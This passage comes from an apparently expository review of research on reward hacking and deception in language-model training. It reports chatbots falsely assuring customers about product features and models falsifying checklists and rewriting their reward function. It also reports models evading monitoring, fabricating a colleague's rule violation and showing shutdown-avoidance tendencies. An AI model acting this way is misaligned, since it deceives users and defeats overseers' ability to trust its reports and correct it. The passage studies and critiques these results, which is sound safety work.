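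| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Customers still rated the chatbot about 4.9 out of 5 on average. Satisfaction rose throughout this training while utility fell. When training used hindsight, both rose, although a utility of 0.18 is only modestly better than buying nothing.

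Under immediate feedback, PPO did more harm than DPO, probably because PPO keeps sampling new answers and scoring them with a reward model that has learned the customer's mistakes.

In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the chatbots trained on immediate feedback told people about the cheapest product, where the incentive to make a false claim is strongest. When Llama-3-8B's table showed that the product lacked the desired feature, the model claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the table left the feature unspecified, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model took to be true. Those answers changed much less than its claims to customers, so the training seems to have weakened the link between the two more than it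 damaged the model's knowledge.

### The same chatbots with human customers

The simulated customer might have been unusually gullible, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers the models had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

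| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so their immediate ratings did not reflect the difference in utility. A participant's first rating correlated with how well the purchase served them for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no detectable correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback.

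The near-tie also suggests that real customers may push a chatbot towards false promises less strongly than the simulated customer did. The simulated ratings in the earlier table differ widely between the arms, though they come from a different model. The study also used only ten scenarios, and its significance tests appear to treat participants who saw the same prepared answers as independent. However, the advantage in utility and later ratings was consistent across scenarios, so a few unusual products are unlikely to explain it.

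In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. That is encouraging, but a simulator that matched the majority's choice only 74% of the time would match it in all ten scenarios about once in 20 tries.

### Why a simulated outcome can be enough

It may seem odd that an invented outcome can make a chatbot more honest. The explanation depends on whose beliefs determine the score. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the facts about the products. Let $U(s,z)$ be the utility the customer can expect, given those facts and what someone in that state of mind will go on to do. In simplified notation, the immediate and hindsight scores are

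$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In $V_{\text{now}}$, the facts come from the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot has just helped to form. In $V_{\text{later}}$, they come from a simulator $P$ with its own information $w$. The chatbot can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the customer believe that a cheap television has 8K resolution, but it can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only by leading the customer to a purchase that turns out well in the simulation.

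This works only if the conversation can't affect what the simulator treats as fact. If the simulator is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt that generates those facts. The simulator may still be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot claims, so a bolder lie doesn't lead to a better outcome. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, PPO training still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator.

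An agent can still learn to give bad advice from simulator errors that don't depend on what it says. Suppose a simulator assumes that 40% of budget fares include a checked bag when only 20% do. The booking agent gains nothing by lying about bags, but it can gain by steering travellers towards budget fares, because the simulated trips go better than real ones would. A developer should therefore compare simulated outcomes with real ones for each kind of recommendation, since a good overall average could hide an error in one kind.

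Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead the rater needs to see. If each later step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards per step span a range of $\Delta$, then stopping after $N$ steps misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Delta=1$, the error could be as large as 3.1 after ten steps but is less than 0.05 after 50. The bound covers consequences that arrive after the rating, but not earlier ones that the rater never finds out about.

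### What the customer still can't see

An example from Liang and colleagues shows the problem. A customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, one at $950 and one at $770. A third costs $584, but the table doesn't list its rack type. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that the $584 model has adjustable racks. The one trained with partial hindsight avoids that lie but says that only the $950 model meets the requirement. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no way of knowing that the $770 model would have worked too. The purchase has a utility of 0.81, and the customer's later rating can't reflect the loss from missing the cheaper model.

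With partial hindsight, customers learn about what they chose but little about what they missed. In the human study, people who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so a chatbot could wrongly talk someone out of a good purchase and the later rating would not show it. Oracle hindsight would address both problems, but outside a simulation few raters will learn how every alternative would have turned out.

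Liang and colleagues also caution that a single simulated outcome may not capture decisions with many stages, and that people with different preferences or tolerance for risk may value the same outcome differently. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate, but whether someone should have changed careers is much harder, and a simulated answer might add little to the rater's own guess.

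### Penalising false beliefs at the end of a conversation

A second study reduced deception with rewards based on whole conversations, but for a different reason. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model to play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. The seller knows five facts about the house, such as whether it has a garage. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs are after the conversation than before it, divided by the number of messages the seller sent:

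$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ gives the true value of each of the five facts as a one or a zero, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ messages, as estimated by a language model. The double bars mean the sum of the errors over the five facts. If the buyer starts out wrong about one fact and ends up wrong about three after four messages, the score is $(3-1)/4=0.5$.

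The measure concerns the effect on the listener, so it can detect deception by a seller who never lies but whose vague praise leads the buyer to assume there is a garage. On 60 conversations, it correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. However, a seller who leaves an existing false belief uncorrected scores zero, and before any rescaling, a seller can lower the score by spreading the same deception over more messages.

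After each conversation, Abdulhai and colleagues computed a reward from the seller's success at the task, a penalty for deception, or both. The table gives the average results, with belief misalignment rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
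| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, deception penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, deception penalty only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model to 0.11 with PPO. The percentage is hard to interpret because zero on the rescaled measure doesn't mean zero deception. The original scores on this task run from about −1, when the conversation corrects the buyer's beliefs, to 0.5. The paper is also inconsistent about whether training began from the base model or the instruction-tuned one. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the reduction.

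The gain came from the penalty, since KTO lowered belief misalignment only when the reward included it. Every KTO and PPO run used a reward computed after the whole conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't train a version with a shorter horizon, so their results can't show that the longer one helped. The task-only run is also a weak control. It lowered the task reward from 0.52 to 0.40, so it provides little evidence about how honesty changes when a seller gets better at selling.

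The penalty didn't need to come at the end of the conversation either. The total change in the buyer's beliefs is the sum of the changes after each message, so a judge with the five facts could score each message as the seller sends it. To test whether the longer horizon matters, an experimenter could credit each message with only the change it causes in one arm, and with all later changes as well in the other. If both arms became equally honest, the judge's access to the facts would be enough to explain the improvement.

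Fine-tuning on the filtered conversations, the nearest equivalent to a round of expert iteration, reached 0.25 without losing task reward. Abdulhai and colleagues don't explain what the filter selected for, but the result suggests that a simple filter can achieve much of the gain.

### More truth or more influence?

RLHS made chatbots more honest by scoring them later, but in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, counting later reward led the agent to use its summaries to pass on forbidden information. To tell which effect to expect, a developer can ask whether the longer horizon gives the evaluator more accurate information or gives the agent more influence over what the evaluator sees. In RLHS, whether the purchase met the requirement depended on the product's features, which the chatbot couldn't change, while in the loan task the later decision depended on a summary the agent had written.

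An adviser is supposed to influence the outcome, for instance by helping a customer find a suitable television. The danger is that the adviser influences the evidence about the outcome, or the standard the evaluator uses to judge it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out the theory behind this distinction. A longer horizon can reveal the long-term harm of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately but erodes a user's trust. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. But a longer horizon also makes new kinds of influence possible and gives them time to increase reward. In another example, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, but this becomes worthwhile only from the third step onwards. The paper concludes that changing the horizon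 alone isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

It also warns against relying on a person's final judgement, because an agent may have changed what that person wants. RLHS largely avoided this problem by giving each customer a fixed requirement. A real customer who talks to a chatbot for months might come to want whatever it is best at selling, and would then sincerely praise the chatbot.

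Suppose the booking agent tells a traveller that a fare includes a checked bag. If the traveller rates the answer after the trip, they will already have found out at the airline's desk whether that was true, and nothing the agent wrote could have changed the charge. Training on the later rating should therefore discourage false claims about bags.

Now suppose the agent books trips for a company, and its manager stops checking each booking. Instead, the manager scores the agent at the end of the month from a report the agent writes. The manager waits longer but learns only what the agent includes, so training on this score would reward leaving out missed connections. Compiling the report from the airline's records would make the wait useful again, because the manager would see which connections were missed.

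Both effects occur when the traveller rates the agent after the trip but the agent keeps sending messages along the way. The traveller finds out whether the forty-minute connection was long enough, but the agent can blame the airline if it wasn't. In the earlier flattery example, 40% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones passed when rated after the trip, so flattery declined. Suppose the agent's excuses win over half of the travellers who would have marked a flattering answer down, and don't change how often candid answers pass. Flattering answers then pass 70% of the time, so flattery grows again. Flattery grows only if the excuses win over more than a third of these travellers. If they won over a quarter, flattery would still decline, but more slowly.

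An experimenter can measure the two effects separately by removing the agent's follow-up messages from a random sample of trips and changing nothing else. Ratings from those trips show how travellers judge the outcome itself. If ratings are higher when the agent sends messages but travellers miss connections just as often, the messages are improving the rating without improving the trip. A developer could then train only on ratings from trips without messages, or replace the ratings with the airline's record of who made the connection.

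## Whether learned reward hacking spreads to other tasks

A booking agent that has learned to place unpaid holds can fool one checker. The greater worry is that it might also fool checkers on tasks it wasn't trained on, for instance by padding an expenses report. The formula for a perfect round treats each situation separately, so it can't be used to predict whether this will happen. Researchers have had to test it by training a model on tasks where hacking is rewarded, then counting how often it hacks on tasks it hasn't seen.

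Expert iteration suits these tests because small teams could run it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and count the hacks in the training data before each round. Testing the model after every round also shows when hacking first appears on unseen tasks.

### From flattery to tampering with the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) arranged five tasks, from mild to serious, in which a model could earn a high reward by misbehaving. They trained the model on the first four in turn. It could agree with a user's political views in the first, overpraise a user's bad poetry in the second, and falsely report that a checklist was complete in the third and fourth, which were two versions of the same situation. They used the fifth task only for testing. It gave the model a mock copy of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward.

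The trained model sometimes rewrote that function, although it had never practised doing so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that this happened less than 1% of the time, and that neither retraining the model to stop gaming nor training it to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review mainly questions the curriculum, since ordinary training may never lead a model through a series of increasingly gameable tasks. A rate below 1% could still matter if a developer later trained on a task like the fifth, because the filter would keep those few rollouts and training on them would make tampering more common.

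### Spread across eight sets of questions

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions with gameable rewards. On the four training sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo could earn reward by agreeing with a user's opinion or factual mistake, by giving a person the answer they wrongly believed was correct, or by choosing the answer for which the grader had promised the most points. The four test sets involved more serious misconduct. In one, an email assistant was rewarded for hiding a complaint about its behaviour from its owner.

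The model first learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad, then went through 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, it answered 400 training questions five times each and was fine-tuned on its best-scoring answer to each one. Keeping the best of five strengthens a hack quickly, because if the model uses a hack in 20% of its answers, at least one of five answers will contain it 67% of the time.

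After training, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on the test sets as before. The increase ranged from one percentage point on the email task to 19 points on a task about choosing between two pieces of code. One of the code task's tests was wrong, so the good code failed it, and the prompt said that only the tests would count. The 19-point increase is hard to interpret because a model that chose the bad code may have been gaming the reward or just following the prompt.

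The 2.6-fold increase also includes any effect of fine-tuning itself. In a related experiment, even fine-tuning on demonstrations of honest answers raised the rate of hacking in most settings. In a third, better-controlled experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues collected the model's own answers to the opinion questions, then fine-tuned one copy on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unfiltered answers. The first copy hacked more than the second on every set except the code and email tasks. Both copies learned from the model's own answers to the same kind of question, so the difference probably comes from selecting answers that agreed with the user.

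After the 15 rounds, the model's reasoning referred more often to the user's beliefs and to how a grader would evaluate the answer, according to a comparison by GPT-4. Such reasoning would help with almost any gameable task, so reinforcing it could explain why the hacking spread. It can't be the whole explanation, because models trained without a scratchpad also hacked more on unseen datasets.

### One attempt or five

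McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the five-task curriculum with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with ordinary safety training. They replaced the political questions with philosophical ones to comply with OpenAI's fine-tuning policy. They did one round of expert iteration on each training task.

In one arm, the model had a single attempt at each task, while in the other it had up to five attempts within one conversation. If an attempt scored low, the researchers showed the model the score and asked it to reflect on how to improve. The conversation ended when an attempt passed, and only that attempt went into the training data. The researchers then gave the models from both arms the same tests, with a single attempt at each.

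Repeated attempts led the model to hacks that it almost never found in a single attempt. Before any fine-tuning, gpt-4o-mini never falsified the harder of the two checklists in over 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of conversations with repeated attempts. More capable models did so in up to 97% of such conversations. After the curriculum, the multi-attempt arm tampered with its reward in two of three runs, though rarely, while the single-attempt arm never did.

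Allowing five attempts lengthens the episode horizon while the model generates training data, because it can build on its earlier attempts, but doesn't lengthen the other two horizons. Each attempt was scored as soon as it ended, and training didn't reinforce the failed attempts or reflections that came before a success. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a later reward strengthens an earlier step.

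It also changed more than the number of attempts, since the researchers showed the model its scores and asked it to think about raising them. Because no honest answer could pass, that request may have pushed the model towards gaming the task. A third arm could allow five attempts without showing scores, and a fourth could show scores without asking the model to think about raising them.

### How much three runs can show

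McKee-Reid and colleagues gave both arms the same output-token budget, so the arms had different numbers of training examples. They ended a run if a task produced fewer than ten examples. The table shows the examples from each of the three runs.

| Training task | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing about philosophy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overpraising poetry | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
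| First checklist | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, stopped at 5 |
| Second checklist | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

The first checklist was the limiting step for the single-attempt runs. Two of the three couldn't produce ten successes from 1.5 million tokens. The third produced 19, and after fine-tuning on those it falsified the second checklist 342 times using only 100,000 tokens. That is a large change from 19 examples, but the two checklist tasks differ only in how the file looks, so the result is weak evidence about how far the habit spreads.

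Only one single-attempt run and two multi-attempt runs completed all four training tasks. The extra attempts may therefore have led to tampering only because they let the model find enough hacks for the curriculum to continue, and those hacks may have spread no further than hacks from single attempts. A run that stopped early is a missing result, since it might have produced tampering with a larger budget. Counting it as showing no tampering makes the single-attempt method look safer than the evidence warrants.

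The test for tampering used 1,024 attempts per model. A model that tampers once in 1,000 attempts on average would show no tampering in 36% of such tests. The small number of runs limits the conclusions even more. If the method made no difference and two of the six runs were going to produce tampering anyway, both would be in the multi-attempt arm one time in five.

The experiment shows that gpt-4o-mini can tamper with its reward without training on that task, since a single case is enough to establish that. It also shows that repeated attempts with feedback can help expert iteration overcome the shortage of successful samples described earlier. It can't show that repeated attempts make tampering more likely, and McKee-Reid and colleagues claim only that such attempts "may" increase it.

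### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Later studies used larger reinforcement learning runs to test whether a model that learns to hack also behaves badly where there is nothing to hack. Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it give harmful and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

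In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models knew about the available hacks in advance, either from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, that the researchers had added to their earlier training. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in separate tests. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, largely prevented this wider misbehavior, though the models still hacked.

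In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with open models and tasks, because Anthropic hasn't released the ones it used. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems with three known hacks. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings, but even in the runs with the worst behaviour, they misbehaved only about 4% to 6% of the time on average across the misalignment tests. With documents instead of hints, both Olmo models learned to hack and misbehaved 6% to 13% of the time on average, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack.

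Most of the increase in misbehaviour came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by fabricating a rule violation by a human colleague. The smaller Olmo model did this 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another with a different random seed. An average over several tests hides how serious and how narrow this behaviour is. The comparison with models trained the same way but with the hacks disabled also matters, because one of those models drifted slightly towards misbehaviour too.

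Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about two hacks. Misalignment rose in the runs that learned to hack and stayed flat in the others. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that never hacked.

A few more runs can also make a difference between models harder to attribute to chance. They compared five runs of the ordinary model with four runs of a model that had first read documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. All four of those runs scored higher for misalignment than any run of the ordinary model (0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36). There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so chance alone would produce this separation less than 1% of the time. With six runs, there are only 20 ways to form two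 groups of three, so even a perfect separation in one direction would happen by chance 5% of the time.

### Hacking without wider misalignment

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of hackable tasks, nearly all in software engineering. They gave the models no documents or hints and let them discover the hacks.

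Both models became frequent hackers and hacked more on unseen tasks, including a chess game in which they could cheat. But the hacking spread unevenly. On an unfamiliar task, a model often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped, even when a little exploration would have found an easy one. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them. They add that a slight penalty on long outputs during training may have discouraged exploration. If so, this is another case in which pressure towards short attempts made models less persistent, here in looking for exploits.

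They found almost no wider misalignment. Scores stayed near zero on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. They don't take this as evidence that more capable models will be safe, and they warn that their training may have been too weak. One commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment through reward hacking also failed and went unpublished. If that is right, the effect is less reliable than it appears from the published studies.

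An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 found more serious behaviour, with similar limits on how far it spread. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It hadn't behaved comparably before this training, according to the Japanese trade site ITmedia (2026). But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

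Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes the hacking as spreading from graded tasks to other graded tasks. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, unless the researchers made the request look like part of a graded task. The next section discusses whether this means that the model wants reward.

Training sets rarely consist entirely of hackable environments, but flawed environments are common enough to matter. ITmedia reports that Anthropic reviewed its production environments in April 2026 and found problems in over 10% of them, including hackable rewards, broken tasks and faulty settings.

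### Why the results disagree

These studies differ in several ways at once, so none of the following explanations has had a clean test.

| Study | Models | How the models learned about hacks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or hints | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents or hints | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Hints, some with documents | Clear |
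| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Their own exploration | Almost none |

**Documents about hacking** may link hacking to bad character before the model does it. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on text that discusses hacking without demonstrating it can make a model hack more or less often. In the AISI experiments, documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before reinforcement learning began. Misalignment can also occur without documents, as MacDiarmid and colleagues and Jose and Stastny both found in models that had only hints.

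The effect of documents is also hard to predict. Jose and Stastny's documents described hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and the model trained on them repeated this view even under hostile questioning. After learning to hack, that model still became more misaligned than the ordinary model. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct instead of replacing it.

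Prompts can change how a model interprets a hack. In the AISI experiments, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, so every successful hack also disobeyed an instruction. Inoculation prompting worked in two of the studies, which suggests that this interpretation matters. However, Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it, and Yudelson and Ivanov got no misalignment when they told their model that hacking was evil. The evil-warning test was weak because they added the warning for only about 50 steps, after the model was already hacking habitually.

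Researchers disagree about whether more varied **training tasks** cause more misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect that they do, because a model can memorise three hacks without changing much else. Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety and found less misalignment. They suggest that a few repeated hacks might give the model a single identity as a cheat, while many different ones teach separate skills. Neither account fits all the results. Anthropic found misalignment with tasks that were probably at least as varied as Yudelson and Ivanov's, and Jose and Stastny got a clear effect with two hacks.

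The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-OSS 120B showed little wider misalignment in the AISI experiments too, and in one setting training reduced it. But both GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code.

That result suggests another explanation, the use of written examples rather than ones sampled from the model. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on 1,073 short conversations, written by GPT-4o, in which an assistant games a harmless task. The models went on to hack in new ways, and some became more broadly misaligned. A written example can be very unlike anything the model would say, so fitting it may require a larger change in how the model presents itself than fitting a sampled hack, which the model already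 produces some of the time. But Yudelson and Ivanov's two kinds of training also differed in content, since insecure code harms the user in a way that passing a faulty test may not.

Expert iteration could separate several of these explanations because it trains on a saved dataset that the experimenter can edit. Suppose an agent produces 500 rollouts that contain hacks. After the experimenter removes those whose reasoning mentions the original instruction, one copy of the model could train on the rest with a prompt that forbids hacking, and another with a prompt that permits it. Both copies would learn from identical actions, whereas in reinforcement learning, changing the prompt also changes how soon the model starts to hack. A third copy could train on hacks that another model wrote for the same tasks.

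The same approach could test the effect of the horizon, which none of the larger studies varied. One arm would train on single-step hacks and the other on hacks that need early preparation, with equal numbers of examples and tokens from the same tasks. If the second arm hacked more on unseen tasks, that would suggest that the planning behind a long exploit spreads further than a single trick. Telling such a difference from chance would take at least four or five runs per arm.

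## What trained behaviour can and cannot show about motives

The Claude model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments cheated mainly on tasks that looked graded. A model whose goal was reward would do this, but so would one that had only learned to cheat when a task showed signs of grading. Training scores can't distinguish the two, because both would earn the same reward on the training tasks.

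### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose the booking agent has learned to place unpaid holds. A researcher could make any of four claims about it, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | For the booking agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour became more frequent | It places holds in 59% of rollouts, up from 10% | The same tests before and after training, a control arm trained on random rollouts, repeated runs |
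| It appears in new settings | It also pads expenses reports | Tasks unlike the training tasks, and the original model's rate on them |
| The model pursues reward | It places holds because it expects them to score well | Behaviour that changes when only its beliefs about the score change |
| Its goals reach beyond the episode | It gives up score on this booking for the sake of something later | Choices in which the current score conflicts with later effects |

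A behaviour can become more frequent without any motive behind it. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open language models, mentions that extensive long-horizon training makes small models prone to repetitive loops. These loops don't show that the models want to repeat themselves.

A behaviour that spreads to new tasks (see the previous section) is somewhat better evidence of a motive, but a general habit can spread too. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. If a reward-seeking agent and a habitual one would both place holds in 90% of rollouts, then seeing a thousand holds does not change the odds between the two explanations.

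### Did training create the behaviour?

Before asking about motives, a researcher should check whether the original model already behaved this way occasionally. The usual tool is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

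If two of 100 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 2% and pass@50 is 75%. Researchers can apply the same formula to an exploit by counting the attempts that contain it.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues began a dispute about whether training adds new solutions, with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models solved more problems when both had very many attempts. They took this to mean that training had mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. Other researchers replied that longer training could produce solutions that the base model didn't find even in many attempts. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites recent work that suggests training can concentrate probability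 on solutions the base model already has. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a unit test.) The comparisons by Oh and colleagues and by Havrilla and colleagues, described earlier, fit that view, since neither found that training added solutions.

Pass@k is a rough guide to what a model can do. When $k$ is large, a model can pass by guessing. Ten random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time. A long agent task is harder to pass by luck. A behaviour can also be too rare to appear in the samples. If an exploit never appears in 10,000 rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Whether a behaviour appears also depends on the set-up. Before fine-tuning, McKee-Reid and colleagues' model falsified the harder checklist only when it had several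 attempts in one conversation.

A researcher who can read both models' token probabilities has another option. They can take the new model's rollouts that contain the exploit $B$ and calculate how likely the old model was to produce them:

$$p_{\mathrm{old}}(B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}\left[\mathbf{1}[\tau\in B]\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\tau)}\right]$$

This can detect exploits that occur at rates far too low to find by sampling. But the ratio varies enormously over hundreds of actions, so this method works best for short exploits. It also misses any version of the exploit that the new model no longer uses.

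It also matters which earlier model the researcher tests. The K2 Team put recordings of agents at work into their models' training well before reinforcement learning began, so a habit present "before RL" could still come from training. They have released checkpoints from every stage, so a researcher could trace a habit back through all of them, which outsiders can't do for most models.

Expert iteration is especially easy to interpret as only amplifying what the original model already did. Unless the developer adds demonstrations, every example in the first round comes from that model, so the filter can only keep behaviour the model could already produce. Behaviour that looks new in a later round may also come from an existing tendency. Suppose the agent places a hold in 0.1% of its rollouts, and in 1% of those it also edits the booking record to show a payment. The edit then occurs about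 once in 100,000 rollouts, so a batch of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it. If training raises holds to 50% and the agent still edits the record in 1% of those cases, the edit will appear in about five of every 1,000 rollouts.

Amplification doesn't rule out a motive. A language model can imitate many kinds of writer, including people who try to work out what an examiner wants. A filter could make that style of reasoning more common, much as references to the grader became more common in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' model. But an experimenter who finds only amplification doesn't need to assume that training created a new goal.

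### How the start and end of training can mislead

Whether a behaviour appears to become more or less frequent during training can depend on when the experimenter measures it. Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, at 16 points in its fine-tuning. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts about behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding misconduct. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental behaviour. The table gives seven of the 16 results.

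| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The behaviour nearly doubled by step 200, was back near its starting rate by step 800, and had fallen to half that rate by the last checkpoint, so the apparent effect of training depends on which checkpoint is compared with the first. Although the overall rate at step 800 was close to the starting rate, 22 of the 76 responses had switched category by then, 12 in one direction and ten in the other.

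Most of the rise came from DPO, before RLVR started. RLVR added at most six more instrumental responses. That figure comes from the highest of 13 noisy checkpoints, so chance probably inflates it. The judging was also weak at that checkpoint, step 200. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses, and a judge that labelled nothing as instrumental would have agreed on 54%.

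The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 13 responses stopped being instrumental and three became so. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version also found a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. However, the judges' 88% agreement on the final model is weak evidence that their labels are reliable, because a judge that labelled no responses as instrumental would have reached the same figure. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If the model's reasoning grew longer during RLVR, as often happens, some responses from later checkpoints may have ended before any instrumental behaviour could appear.

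The study did not vary the horizon, and its prompts ask for a written response instead of a series of actions, so it isn't evidence for or against the idea that long tasks teach power-seeking. It does show that an experimenter should test every round, since three rounds of expert iteration could easily end during a temporary rise.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can test whether a model pursues reward by changing what the model believes earns reward and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, developed a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

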